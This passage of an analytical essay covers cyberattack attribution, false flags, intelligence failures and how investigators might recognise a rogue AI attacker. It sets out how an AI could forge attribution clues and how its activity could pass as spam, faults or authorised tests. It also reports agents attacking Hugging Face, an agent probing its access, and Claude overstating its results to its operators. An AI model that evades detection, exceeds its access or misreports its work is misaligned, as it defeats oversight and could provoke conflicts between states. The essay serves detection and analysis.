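These cases are all failures because a successful false flag is recorded as someone else's attack. The known cases therefore can't show how often false flags work. In a hypothetical example where investigators had exposed five, the public record would contain the same five cases whether states had run six or 20.

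The people who solve such cases disagree about whether attackers can be reliably identified. On the day Kaspersky announced the forged header, its researcher Vitaly Kamluk said that attribution was "getting impossible" (The Japan Times, 2018). After the Turla case, Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said his agency's capabilities would "ultimately identify" attackers who tried to mask their identity, though he could know this only about attackers the agency had identified.

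Better forgeries may exist. Kaspersky later wrote that the Olympic attackers had made "serious mistakes", and these were avoidable. If the officers had built their wiper with the 1998 toolset, its header would have agreed with its code, and Kaspersky would have had only the password and the motive to weigh against a perfect match. Kaspersky also suggested that the attack might have been an experiment to see how researchers would react to false flags.

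However, to keep working, a false flag has to survive every later leak, defection and re-examination, and the British agency did revise its account of Neuron and Nautilus. Talos also observed that organisations with intercepted communications or human sources may be the least likely to share what they know, for fear of revealing how they know it. An agency could therefore be privately certain that a rival was framed while newspapers and allies kept blaming that rival.

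### An AI as the forger

A capable AI could avoid many of the mistakes that exposed these human teams. It could write Russian without an online translator. GRU officers reportedly studied Lazarus's code in the months before the Olympics, and an agent could do that work much faster. Agents have already imitated the techniques of known groups, though imperfectly. An agent could also run Kaspersky's published tests on its own forgery before using it. It would still have to guess what evidence agencies hold in secret, which is the forger's greatest difficulty.

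Investigators of a rogue AI would lack much of the evidence available against human hackers. The GRU hackers worked in units with supervisors and, according to the indictment, celebrated the NotPetya attack. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* lists Google, Facebook and Twitter alongside British intelligence among those that helped, which suggests that account records and secret sources both contributed. A rogue AI has no colleagues who might defect or be overheard, so investigators would depend more on its operator's logs.

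Investigators would first have to find the operator. In the TV5Monde and Turla cases, they identified the real attacker because they already knew of it and had records of its servers and malware. They would have no such records for a rogue AI carrying out its first operation. They might prove that its clues were forged, as Kaspersky did in March 2018, and still not know who forged them. They might also wrongly blame a hostile government, since planted evidence looks like the work of one. Talos began its search for the culprit by observing that "the malware did not write itself", which was reasonable in 2018 but is no longer a safe assumption.

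Checking for motive is the method least likely to work in a standoff. It helped clear North Korea in 2018 because the country had little reason to disrupt a ceremony that its leader's sister was attending. But a state on the edge of war with its neighbour has a clear motive to attack that neighbour's power grid, so checking for motive would not help an investigator spot forged evidence against it.

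Intelligence from inside the accused state would still be useful. An agency that could read the rival's military communications might notice that nobody had planned the attack and that officers seemed surprised by it. This evidence does not depend on who the real attacker was, so it could clear a state framed by an AI as readily as one framed by a human team. But an agency can rarely be sure that it has seen everything, and its government would still have forged clues that pointed to the rival.

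## Ordinary explanations that would absorb rogue AI activity

A rogue AI could go unrecognised without forging anything, because the people who first notice its activity will usually have a familiar explanation ready. Most organisations sort security incidents through triage. When monitoring software raises an alert or an employee reports something odd, an analyst on duty decides within minutes or hours whether the problem is real, how serious it is and what kind it is. The analyst checks whether maintenance was scheduled, whether the account's owner recognises the activity, and whether the same alert has turned out to be harmless before. The analyst then closes the case or passes it to the team that handles that kind of problem.

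The explanation an organisation reaches depends on which team investigates, because each team looks for the causes it knows. Mail administrators block a sender, software engineers look for a bug, and lawyers interview an employee. Few of them have reason to ask whether an AI system acted on its own. Closed cases are also hard to reopen, since many organisations delete detailed logs after a few weeks or months.

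A default explanation is the familiar cause to which investigators assign unusual activity before looking further. Seven of them could cover most of what a rogue AI might do:

| Default explanation | Rogue AI activity it could cover | What should reopen the question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spam | Mass emails, fake accounts, unwanted code contributions | The sender answers replies sensibly and wants access, not money |
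| Faulty software | Deleted files, sudden heavy load, endless repeated requests | The "fault" takes a new form after engineers block it |
| Misconfiguration | New permissions, exposed servers, disabled logging | No employee or scheduled job made the change, or it returns after a repair |
| Authorised test | Scanning, password guessing, break-ins from a tester's machines | The activity reaches systems outside the test or continues after it ends |
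| Insider | Files copied through an employee's account | The employee was demonstrably somewhere else |
| Criminals | Stolen passwords, hijacked computing power | Nobody demands a ransom, sells the data or collects any money |
| Foreign state | Long, quiet access to government or infrastructure networks | The same intruder attacks the suspected state too, or an operator finds matching logs |

These signs show that the first explanation no longer fits, but they don't prove that an AI was responsible. A human intruder also changes approach when blocked, and a thief with an employee's password can log in while the employee is on a plane.

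People who attributed a rogue AI's activity to spam, faults, misconfiguration or authorised tests would miss the AI without blaming any state. In 2026, for example, recipients deleted some agent activity as spam. An operator's own staff would find the authorised-test explanation especially easy to believe. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, so anyone glancing at the agents' logs would have expected to see hacking.

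The danger between states begins when investigators choose the explanation in the last row of the table. They have sometimes chosen it even when no one had forged evidence to mislead them, and in two American cases no attack had occurred.

### A burnt-out pump and an email check

In November 2011, a water pump failed at the Curran-Gardner Public Water District near Springfield, Illinois. On 8 November the district called in a computer repairman, who checked the control system's logs and found that someone had connected from a Russian internet address in June. *Comedy of Errors Led to False 'Water-Pump Hack' Report* (Zetter, 2011) recounts that the district told the Environmental Protection Agency as a precaution, and the information then reached the state's terrorism and intelligence centre. On 10 November the centre reported that an intruder from Russia had switched the control system on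 and off until the pump burned out.

The supposed intruder was Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system. He was on holiday in Russia with his family when the district rang his mobile phone and asked him to look at some data. His username was in the log next to the Russian address, but the Associated Press (2011) reported that investigators assumed someone had stolen his password, and nobody phoned him. The centre's report also mentioned months of "glitches" in the remote access system, which Mimlitz attributed to an old computer and a badly done network change.

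A federal team for industrial control systems, ICS-CERT, learned of the report on 16 November and sent people to the site, who interviewed staff, inspected the equipment and collected logs. ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), published 13 days after the original accusation, found no evidence of an intrusion and no malicious traffic from Russia.

A rogue AI using a contractor's password could leave an almost identical log entry. The stolen-password theory would then be correct, and phoning the contractor would still be the right first step, because the contractor would deny having logged in. The investigators' mistake was to reach a conclusion without calling.

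Five years later, an employee checking his email led to suspicion that Russia had hacked Burlington Electric, a city-owned utility in Vermont. On 29 December 2016, the US government announced measures against Russia for interfering in the presidential election and published indicators of compromise from a Russian hacking operation that it called Grizzly Steppe. The utility began scanning for them the next morning. According to MPR News' *U.S. officials say Russia hacked a Vermont utility* (2016), the scan raised an alert when the employee opened his laptop and went to Yahoo's website.

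That evening the *Washington Post* wrongly reported that hackers had penetrated the electricity grid through a Vermont utility. Burlington Electric Department (2016) confirmed that it had "detected the malware" on a single laptop not connected to its grid systems. Vermont's governor accused Vladimir Putin of trying to hack the grid. Over the weekend the utility softened its description to "suspicious Internet traffic".

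The *Post*'s follow-up, reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Vermont utility apparently not a target of Russian hacking*, reported that at least 30 per cent of the internet addresses on the government's list belonged to commonly used services, including servers run by Yahoo and Amazon. The alert therefore meant little, and the government had warned in the document that some of the traffic might be legitimate. Investigators found malicious software on the laptop, but it was a common criminal package with no apparent connection to Grizzly Steppe. Connecticut Public (2016) reported that by 3 January, four days after the alert, federal authorities had told the utility it was unclear whether the threat came from Russia.

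A senior homeland security official defended the list by saying that Russian hackers try to blend into legitimate traffic. Capable hackers generally do, but this reasoning makes almost any ordinary traffic compatible with a Russian operation. The utility had found a match because it was looking for Russian hackers and used a list that would have produced matches at many organisations.

### Teenagers suspected of being governments

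Real attacks have caused similar mistakes. In February 1998, intruders broke into at least 11 US military computer systems while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq. Investigators called the case Solar Sunrise. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defence, described it as the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had yet seen.

A history by the National Security Archive (2023) shows that the evidence against Iraq was circumstantial but quite good. Iraq had barred weapons inspectors from several sites, and about 2,000 US Marines were on their way to the Gulf. The intruders had reached logistics, administration and accounting systems that the military needed to deploy. They had also connected through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (1998), an FBI memo of 18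 February, noted that the scale and timing of the intrusions had raised major concerns at the Defense Department.

The intruders were two teenagers in Cloverdale, California, guided by an older teenager in Israel, Ehud Tenebaum. They had exploited a flaw in a common operating system, and Emirnet was one of several networks they had passed through. Investigators took about three weeks to identify them. Harvard University, whose computers were also on the route, handed over its records, and a private individual kept a computer the intruders had used from deleting old log entries.

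A rogue AI that searched the internet for machines with one particular flaw could accidentally reproduce most of what happened in 1998, if the timing was unlucky. Investigators were able to trace that activity back through the intermediate networks before Washington acted on its suspicion, because the networks' owners cooperated. But military action against Iraq seemed imminent during those three weeks.

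The Mirai botnet caused a briefer scare in 2016. A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that an attacker controls as a group, and Mirai's were largely internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers. On 21 October, less than three weeks before the US presidential election, attackers used a variant of Mirai to flood Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites. Twitter, Netflix and PayPal became unreachable or unreliable for several hours. Experts feared that a state had sponsored the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ex-Rutgers student pleads to cyberattacks, creating IoT botnet that brought down Internet* (2017).

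A respected security writer had already set out the reasoning behind such fears in September. *Someone Is Learning How to Take Down the Internet* (Schneier, 2016) described a series of carefully measured attacks on companies that run the internet's basic infrastructure. Schneier thought the size and persistence of the attacks pointed to a state, with China or Russia as his first guesses, because they did not seem like the work of activists, criminals or researchers. He may have been right about those earlier attacks, but the same reasoning would have led to the wrong conclusion about Dyn.

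Four days after the attack, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that preliminary evidence pointed to a non-state actor, though he did not completely rule out a state, according to Federal Times (2016). Threatpost reported that Flashpoint, a threat intelligence company, was moderately confident that the attack was connected to an online forum for amateur hackers, where someone had published Mirai's source code.

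Identifying the people responsible took much longer. In January 2017, KrebsOnSecurity (2017), a journalist's website, named two men as the likely creators of Mirai. They and a third man, all aged 20 or 21, pleaded guilty that December to running the original botnet, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*. But other people had built the variant that hit Dyn. One of them, a minor at the time, pleaded guilty in December 2020, more than four years after the attack. The group had been trying to knock Sony's PlayStation Network offline, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016*.

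The attackers were focused on a games network, but they caused an outage across much of the American internet shortly before an election, which gave people reason to suspect election interference. The damage was therefore a poor guide to the motive. An AI agent pursuing a narrow task could cause equally disproportionate harm.

In each of these four cases, investigators stopped blaming a foreign state when they found a cause they already understood, such as a worn-out pump or a teenage hacker. With a rogue AI, they might discredit the evidence against the rival but have no obvious alternative explanation. If the attack happened during a crisis, the rival would remain under suspicion.

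### Patience and fake people

Analysts also treat long preparation as a sign that a state is responsible. The best-known recent example involves XZ Utils, a free compression program that many Linux systems include. In March 2024, an engineer discovered that one of its maintainers, who used the name Jia Tan, had hidden a backdoor in it that could have let an attacker take control of affected machines.

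Tan had earned the position by being helpful. The Intercept (2024) traced Tan's contributions back to at least late 2021. Meanwhile, people calling themselves Kumar and Dennis Ens complained that Lasse Collin, the program's longtime maintainer, was too slow, and pressed him to bring in another developer. Several of the people who joined in had never appeared on the project's mailing list before. The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* includes Collin's June 2022 reply, in which he mentioned his mental health, said the project was an unpaid hobby, and suggested that Tan might take on a bigger role.

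Schneier (2024), in *XZ Utils Backdoor*, wrote that the sophistication of the code and this social campaign "scream nation-state operation". The inference rests on the effort involved, since someone had to do skilled work for more than two years and keep up several false identities with no guarantee of success. A criminal would normally want to be paid sooner, whereas an intelligence service can pay salaries for years in return for secret access to a vast number of computers.

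This may well be the right explanation of Jia Tan, but AI agents weaken the reasoning for later cases. An agent doesn't need a salary, and it can run several personas at once, each with its own writing style. It could also submit hundreds of useful contributions much faster than a volunteer working in the evenings. An agent outside anyone's control might not stick to one plan for two years, though it might not need that long. An investigator who found a similar campaign now would have to check records such as who opened the email accounts and who paid for the servers, rather than rely on the campaign's patience as evidence.

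### When everyone expects sabotage

Expectations of sabotage could distort how AI laboratories explain their own failures. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and knowing this would deter states from trying. The sabotage could start with spying and covert interference in a model's training, then move to open cyberattacks on power or cooling systems and finally to physical strikes on data centres. They argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

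Covert sabotage works best when it resembles a malfunction, so a laboratory that expects sabotage has reason to be suspicious of real malfunctions. If a training run keeps failing, some files have disappeared and a monitoring tool has stopped working, the cause could be a software bug, a rival's hackers, or the laboratory's own model interfering with the systems around it.

Investigators' conclusions depend heavily on their prior, the probability they give an explanation before weighing the evidence. To use invented numbers, suppose sabotage always produces a particular pattern of failures and other causes produce it half the time. If engineers start with a 2 per cent prior for sabotage, the pattern raises it to about 4 per cent. If their government has spent months warning them about sabotage and they start at 30 per cent, the same pattern raises it to about 46 per cent. If an AI model caused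 the failures, investigators searching for foreign hackers could leave it running.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to tell one another how they would respond to particular actions. This should reduce misunderstandings about deliberate acts, but it does not help a government decide whether an act was deliberate. Unlike the power company in the substation example, the laboratory controls the systems that failed, so it can restart the training run from a saved copy on isolated machines. If the failure recurs there, foreign hackers working live become a less likely cause, although they could have planted something in the code earlier.

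### Why the familiar explanations usually win

Analysts rely on default explanations because most incidents have ordinary causes. If a company handles 10,000 alerts in a year and one comes from a rogue AI, an analyst who never considers AI will be right about whether a rogue AI was involved 9,999 times. A test that caught every rogue AI and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the other alerts would produce about 100 false alarms for the one real case, and staff would probably start ignoring it after a few months.

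It makes more sense to ask the question only about serious incidents that still don't fit their category after the first checks. There might be a few dozen of these a year, and the checks are often easy. The one needed in Illinois was a phone call to a man whose name was in the log.

Suspecting a foreign state is often reasonable too. In July 2026, officials concluded that Iranian state-sponsored hackers were "likely" behind attacks on water utilities in Minnesota, according to WIRED's *A Leaked Memo Ties Cyberattacks on Minnesota Water Utilities to Iran* (2026). They did not name a specific group, but a federal agency had been warning since April that hackers linked to Iran were targeting the same kind of industrial equipment. That warning may have helped people in Minnesota identify the right culprit, although a similar warning had misled people in Vermont. People remember the false alarms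 because they were wrong, so those cases can't show how often such suspicions are right.

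## Why intelligence analysts settle on the wrong culprit

Serious incidents soon pass from the duty desk to intelligence analysts, who have secret sources, more time and some training in doubting their own conclusions. Four past failures show how they can still cling to a wrong explanation. In all four, the analysts were judging what an adversary intended or possessed and didn't have to identify an unknown attacker, so the cases are evidence of habits of reasoning but can't show how often attribution goes wrong.

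### Soviet missiles in Cuba

On 19 September 1962, American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of the Soviet military build-up in Cuba. They concluded that Moscow was mainly trying to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They also judged that installing nuclear missiles there would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". On 14 October, an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

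Kent (1964), in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, defended his CIA board's estimate of 19 September 1962, which judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put offensive missiles in Cuba. Observers in Cuba supplied more than a thousand pieces of information in the six months before photographs revealed the missiles. The agency's inspector general later picked out eight that could be connected with offensive missiles. Kent thought two or three of these should have made analysts pause, but none had arrived by the date of the estimate. Without direct evidence, the analysts relied on precedent. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises, and the analysts assumed those leaders knew how strongly Americans felt about a communist Cuba. Kent wrote that the board missed the Soviet decision because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

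The estimate has become a standard example of mirror imaging, the assumption that another actor thinks and chooses as the analyst would. Kent was irritated by the charge. He argued that seeing the world through the other side's eyes was the first rule of the job and that analysts didn't need critics to tell them so. But *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007), a reassessment in the CIA's own journal, concluded that the analysts had never examined their picture of a Soviet leader, who was "essentially a Russian-speaking Western rational actor". Khrushchev had calculated that the United States would not act against the missiles once they were operational. The CIA's director, John McCone, had predicted in August that Moscow would take the risk, although he had no proof either.

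Kent listed some conditions that make a foreign leader fairly predictable: the leader is sane and well informed, has to consult advisers, and understands the country's traditional interests. A rogue AI has no advisers to restrain it and no national interest to protect. An analyst who asks what a rival would gain by switching off two substations will usually find an answer, because governments have so many possible aims. In the substation case, the AI agent was only testing what its access allowed.

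### Israel's "conception" and Iraq's weapons

Israeli military intelligence had much more evidence before Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973 than Kent's board had in 1962. Israel's official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), put much of the blame on "the conception", the belief that Egypt would not go to war until its air force could strike deep into Israel and paralyse the main airfields, and that Syria would not launch a full attack without Egypt.

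Egyptian and Syrian forces then massed along the front lines in unprecedented numbers. The analysts decided that Egypt was holding an exercise, as it had before, and that Syria was taking up defensive positions. The day before the war, they still rated the probability of an attack as low, or even "lower than low". At about 4.30 on the morning of the attack, the director of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, warned that war would begin at six that evening, but it began at about two in the afternoon.

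The conception also reduced the chance that anyone would correct it. Zeira was so sure of it that he did not use additional measures that might have produced important information. No other body in Israel assessed intelligence, so ministers received no competing view. Ynetnews reported that David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, told the commission he had believed the exercise would not turn into war because military intelligence was certain. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* reports that an intelligence officer was reprimanded after warning that Syria would attack.

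The CIA veteran Richards Heuer argued in "Keeping an Open Mind", a chapter of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), that major intelligence failures usually come from poor analysis, not missing information. This fits the Yom Kippur War of 1973 better than the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Poor analysis is also the more worrying problem with a rogue AI, because analysts who decided early in a crisis that a rival was testing their country's defences could interpret each strange new intrusion as another test.

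In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The agencies had reasons for suspicion, because Saddam Hussein's government had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had hidden parts of its programmes from UN inspectors in the 1990s. Analysts who knew this history tended to explain missing evidence as further concealment, and by that reasoning no search could have cleared Iraq.

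Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking and favouring evidence for what one already believes. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) note in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* that it is a popular explanation for intelligence agencies' mistaken judgement that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. They cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who found the bias throughout the agencies' work. But Jervis also criticised the official inquiries for their hindsight. He thought better methods would have made the agencies less certain, but would probably not have led them to conclude that Iraq had no such weapons.

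If analysts in the substation case took the lack of intercepted orders as proof of the rival's discipline, they would be repeating the reasoning that analysts used about Iraq.

### The hijacking that analysts thought unlikely

The 9/11 Commission concluded in its 2004 report that the most important failure before the attacks of 11 September 2001 was one of imagination. Yet in 1999, aviation security analysts had listed a suicide hijacking among the ways Osama bin Laden's followers might attack. They judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners, which the analysts took to be their main goal.

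The 9/11 Commission found that the CIA's counterterrorism centre had not analysed how terrorists might use a hijacked aircraft as a weapon. Nor had it worked out which signs could warn of such a plot, like a suspected terrorist learning to fly large jets. The commission wanted agencies to routinely imagine how a surprise attack might happen, work out what signs the preparations would give, and collect information on them.

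Analysts who only add "rogue AI" to a list of threats could repeat the mistake of 1999. To avoid that, they would also have to decide which signs suggest an AI agent acting without human direction, and which AI companies to call when they see those signs.

### How much of this is hindsight

These accounts come from people who already knew what had happened. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, argued that true warnings are hard to recognise among a mass of irrelevant and contradictory reports. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," she wrote, in a passage Heuer quotes.

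Heuer's chapter on hindsight (CIA, 1999) describes experiments in which participants read a short account of a historical event with four possible outcomes and judged how likely each one had been. People who did not know the outcome of a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 gave a British victory a 33.8 per cent chance, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2 per cent. Across six such experiments with 547 people, believing that an outcome had happened roughly doubled its apparent probability. Asking people to ignore what they knew made little difference.

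The objection is strong for Cuba, where the useful reports arrived after the estimate. It also has some force for 1973. Two days before the attack, at least 93 per cent of Egypt's officers did not know it was coming, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*. An Israeli spy who questioned most of those officers could have heard sincere assurances that the preparations were an exercise.

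But some criticisms don't depend on knowing the outcome. Zeira should have used his additional means of collecting information even if Egypt had been holding an exercise, because a mistake would have been so dangerous. McCone's correct prediction is weaker evidence against Kent's board. Smith mentions one scholarly study that found no general lesson in it, and a director who predicts the worst will sometimes be right. Kent also argued in his defence that officials stop listening to analysts who always forecast the worst case. They would soon stop listening to analysts who suggested a rogue AI after every intrusion, too.

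### How the starting assumption can outweigh the evidence

Analysts can weigh evidence correctly and still reach the wrong answer if their priors are badly off. Suppose investigators think an attack on a power grid could be the work of a state, criminals or a rogue AI. In calm times, they assign these prior probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 (invented numbers, for illustration).

They then estimate how likely the evidence would be under each explanation. If a state had carried out the attack, they think there would be a 0.2 chance of seeing this particular evidence. The figure is 0.05 for criminals and 0.8 for a rogue AI. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, tells them to multiply each prior by the matching chance and divide by the total:

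- State: 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.12
- Criminals: 0.39 × 0.05 = 0.0195
- Rogue AI: 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008

The total is 0.1475, so the probability of a rogue AI is 0.008 divided by 0.1475, or about 5 per cent. The evidence was four times as likely under a rogue AI as under a state, but a state was 60 times as likely as a rogue AI before analysts considered the evidence.

In a crisis, the investigators might start by assigning a 90 per cent probability to a state, 9.9 per cent to criminals and 0.1 per cent to a rogue AI. The same evidence then raises the probability of a rogue AI to only about 0.4 per cent, which a government choosing how to respond would almost certainly ignore.

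Now suppose an AI company finds commands in its logs that match the attack, and that such a match is 1,000 times more likely if the company's AI was responsible than if a state or criminals were.

| Explanation | Calm: prior | Calm: after the evidence | Crisis: prior | Crisis: after the evidence | Crisis: after the log match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State | 60% | 81.4% | 90% | 96.9% | 18.3% |
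| Criminals | 39% | 13.2% | 9.9% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Rogue AI | 1% | 5.4% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 81.2% |

One strong piece of evidence can therefore overturn even the crisis assumptions, provided the investigators trust it. If the company were based in the rival state, they might suspect that the rival had forged the logs. If they then decided that the match was only 20 times more likely if a rogue AI was responsible, the probability of a rogue AI would reach only about 8 per cent.

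Investigators who never list rogue AI as a possible explanation have in effect given it a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise that probability, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. They can then read the matching logs only as the work of a state or of criminals. People can abandon their list and start again, as Israeli intelligence did on the last morning, but they may do so very late.

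### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Heuer designed a method, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), partly to stop analysts from leaving out or prematurely dismissing explanations. He thought most analysts pick the answer that seems likeliest, check whether the evidence supports it, and stop if it does. A wrong answer can easily pass this check because much of the evidence also fits other explanations. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the chapter of his book that explains the method, sets out eight steps:

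1. List all the reasonable explanations, with help from colleagues who have different backgrounds. For the substation attack, the list could include the rival, another state posing as the rival, criminals, an insider and a rogue AI.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one. Include assumptions, and anything that should have happened but didn't.
3. Draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each explanation.
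4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to distinguish between the explanations. Add, combine or reword explanations where necessary.
5. Try to disprove each explanation. The one with the least evidence against it is provisionally the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few items, and what would change if they were wrong or forged.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, including the less likely ones.
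8. Identify future events that would suggest the conclusion is wrong.

Heuer warned against rejecting an explanation just because nothing supports it yet. "Unproven hypotheses should be kept alive until they can be disproved," he wrote. His main example was the possibility that an opponent is practising deception. The advice would help analysts keep a rogue AI among the possible culprits, but the Iraq case shows its danger. Analysts there held on to the idea of deception in a form that no evidence could disprove.

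A simplified table for the substation attack shows what the method does well and where it can mislead:

| Evidence | Rival state | Criminals | Rogue AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intruder used a contractor's password | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Rented server in the rival's country | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| No ransom demand | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
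| No intercepted order | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Items against | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows fit every explanation, so the analysts would remove them in step 4. This is useful because the server's location might otherwise dominate the discussion. But an agent acting on nobody's orders could do almost anything, so there will seldom be much evidence against it. The count therefore ranks a rogue AI as the most likely culprit, even though such attacks are much rarer than attacks by states or criminals. Heuer called the count a rough ranking and left the final decision to the analyst, but Dhami and colleagues point out that ACH gives no guidance on how to combine new evidence with prior beliefs.

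### Tests of the method

Dhami and colleagues tested ACH with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. They trained a randomly chosen half in the method for half a day and told them to use it. All 50 then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 clues such as his language and clothing. They also knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each clue was in each tribe. The correct answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46 per cent.

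Only 36 per cent of the ACH group chose Conda, compared with 33 per cent of the untrained analysts, and the difference was not statistically significant. Just 12 per cent of the ACH group used the tribes' population shares, against 52 per cent of the untrained analysts. The shares mattered because, on the published figures, the clues alone fit the Acanda tribe slightly better than the Conda. The Acanda made up only 5 per cent of the population, so they resembled the rogue AI in being a rare explanation that fits the evidence well.

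ACH improved some of the analysts' habits. In the ACH group, 60 per cent checked whether their conclusion would survive a change in assumptions, compared with 4 per cent of the untrained analysts. More of them also considered which clues helped tell the tribes apart. But only 5 of the 25 followed the instruction to judge each tribe solely by the evidence against it, and the ACH group scored the clues less consistently than the untrained analysts.

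Other results are mixed but mostly discouraging. An early paper by Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, found that ACH had significant advantages over less formal approaches, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006). Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, found that the probabilities the ACH group gave in the tribe exercise were less coherent and marginally less accurate. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020) also found no support for the claim that ACH improves probability judgements.

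The instructions for the tribe exercise named all four tribes, so it did not test whether analysts can think of a missing explanation, the step that matters most for a rogue AI. Dhami and colleagues argue that ACH should have performed better on their tidy problem than on real cases, which is reasonable for the steps that weigh evidence. But brainstorming that added one neglected explanation could be valuable even if the rest of the procedure added nothing. Analysts could use ACH to list explanations, then compare them using realistic priors and Bayes' rule.

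### Whether the attention to rogue AI since mid-2026 has helped

Rogue AI has received heavy public attention since the break-in at Hugging Face became known in July 2026. Analysts who follow the news almost certainly know by now that a rogue AI could be responsible, so failing to think of it at all is probably less common. But there is little direct evidence of how often analysts include a rogue AI among their suspects without prompting.

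Analysts may also recognise that an AI agent carried out an attack without considering that nobody ordered it. Even the specialists at Hugging Face, who recognised an autonomous agent, did not at first publicly suggest this possibility. Agents that people direct are also in the news, so they are a more familiar explanation for the same evidence.

If public attention in the invented crisis raised the prior probability of a rogue AI from 0.1 to 1 per cent, and lowered that of a state by the same amount, the original evidence would put the probability of a rogue AI at about 4 per cent instead of 0.4. The state would still be by far the more likely culprit, but a 4 per cent chance of a rogue AI is enough to justify asking AI companies for their logs, and a match in those logs could reverse the conclusion. Public attention therefore helps most if it changes what investigators ask for in the first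 few days.

A hurried search for AI agents could mistake ordinary automated software for one, causing a false alarm like the one that the search for Russian hackers produced at Burlington Electric. Guilty governments can also now blame their own attacks on an AI that nobody controlled, and some people will believe them.

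## Tracing AI-assisted cyber campaigns to human sponsors

Investigators who recognise an AI attacker usually then look for the people directing it. In the first large AI-run campaigns that companies disclosed, in 2025 and 2026, investigators found people in charge, and some companies also named a government. The evidence that people were directing the attacks was usually much stronger than the evidence of whom they worked for.

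### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and labelled GTG-1002. The intruders attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

The operators had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A person entered a target, and the framework divided the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, for separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the operators told the model that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude then mapped the network, found weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. A person had to approve the move from scanning to breaking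 in, the use of stolen passwords on further machines, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes.

Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, judging by the volume, speed and pattern of its activity. At the peak it carried out several operations per second, far more than a person could have managed. It also overstated its results. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as discoveries, so the operators had to check its findings.

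The approvals are strong evidence that people were in charge, but they don't show whom those people worked for. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, and The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes the company as having "high confidence" in that judgement. Anthropic's report contained nothing to connect the accounts with China. It described the operation as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and mentioned signs that the intruders had passed their access to other teams. Either an intelligence service or a large criminal group might work like that.

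Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, complained that Anthropic had given no indicators of compromise and had made its account hard for outsiders to check. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that investigators usually publish such indicators so that other organisations can tell whether the same intruders attacked them. SC Media added that Anthropic had not described its method of attribution and that no government had publicly confirmed the result, though neither point means the attribution was wrong. Indicators might have helped less than usual here because the intruders relied on free security tools instead of custom malware, but possible victims could still have used a list of server addresses to check for an attack.

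Anthropic notified the authorities and shared information with affected organisations, so some governments may have seen more than the public did. The company referred to it later, in September 2026, as a "suspected" state-sponsored campaign. It may have become less sure, or it may just have worded the description differently.

China's embassy in Washington declined to comment on GTG-1002, according to The Express Tribune, which cites The Guardian. When OpenAI published a report three months later, a Chinese representative said they were "not familiar" with the matter and saw no basis for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). Such claims are hard for a government to rebut when the evidence for them has not been published.

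### Two views of a Russian operation

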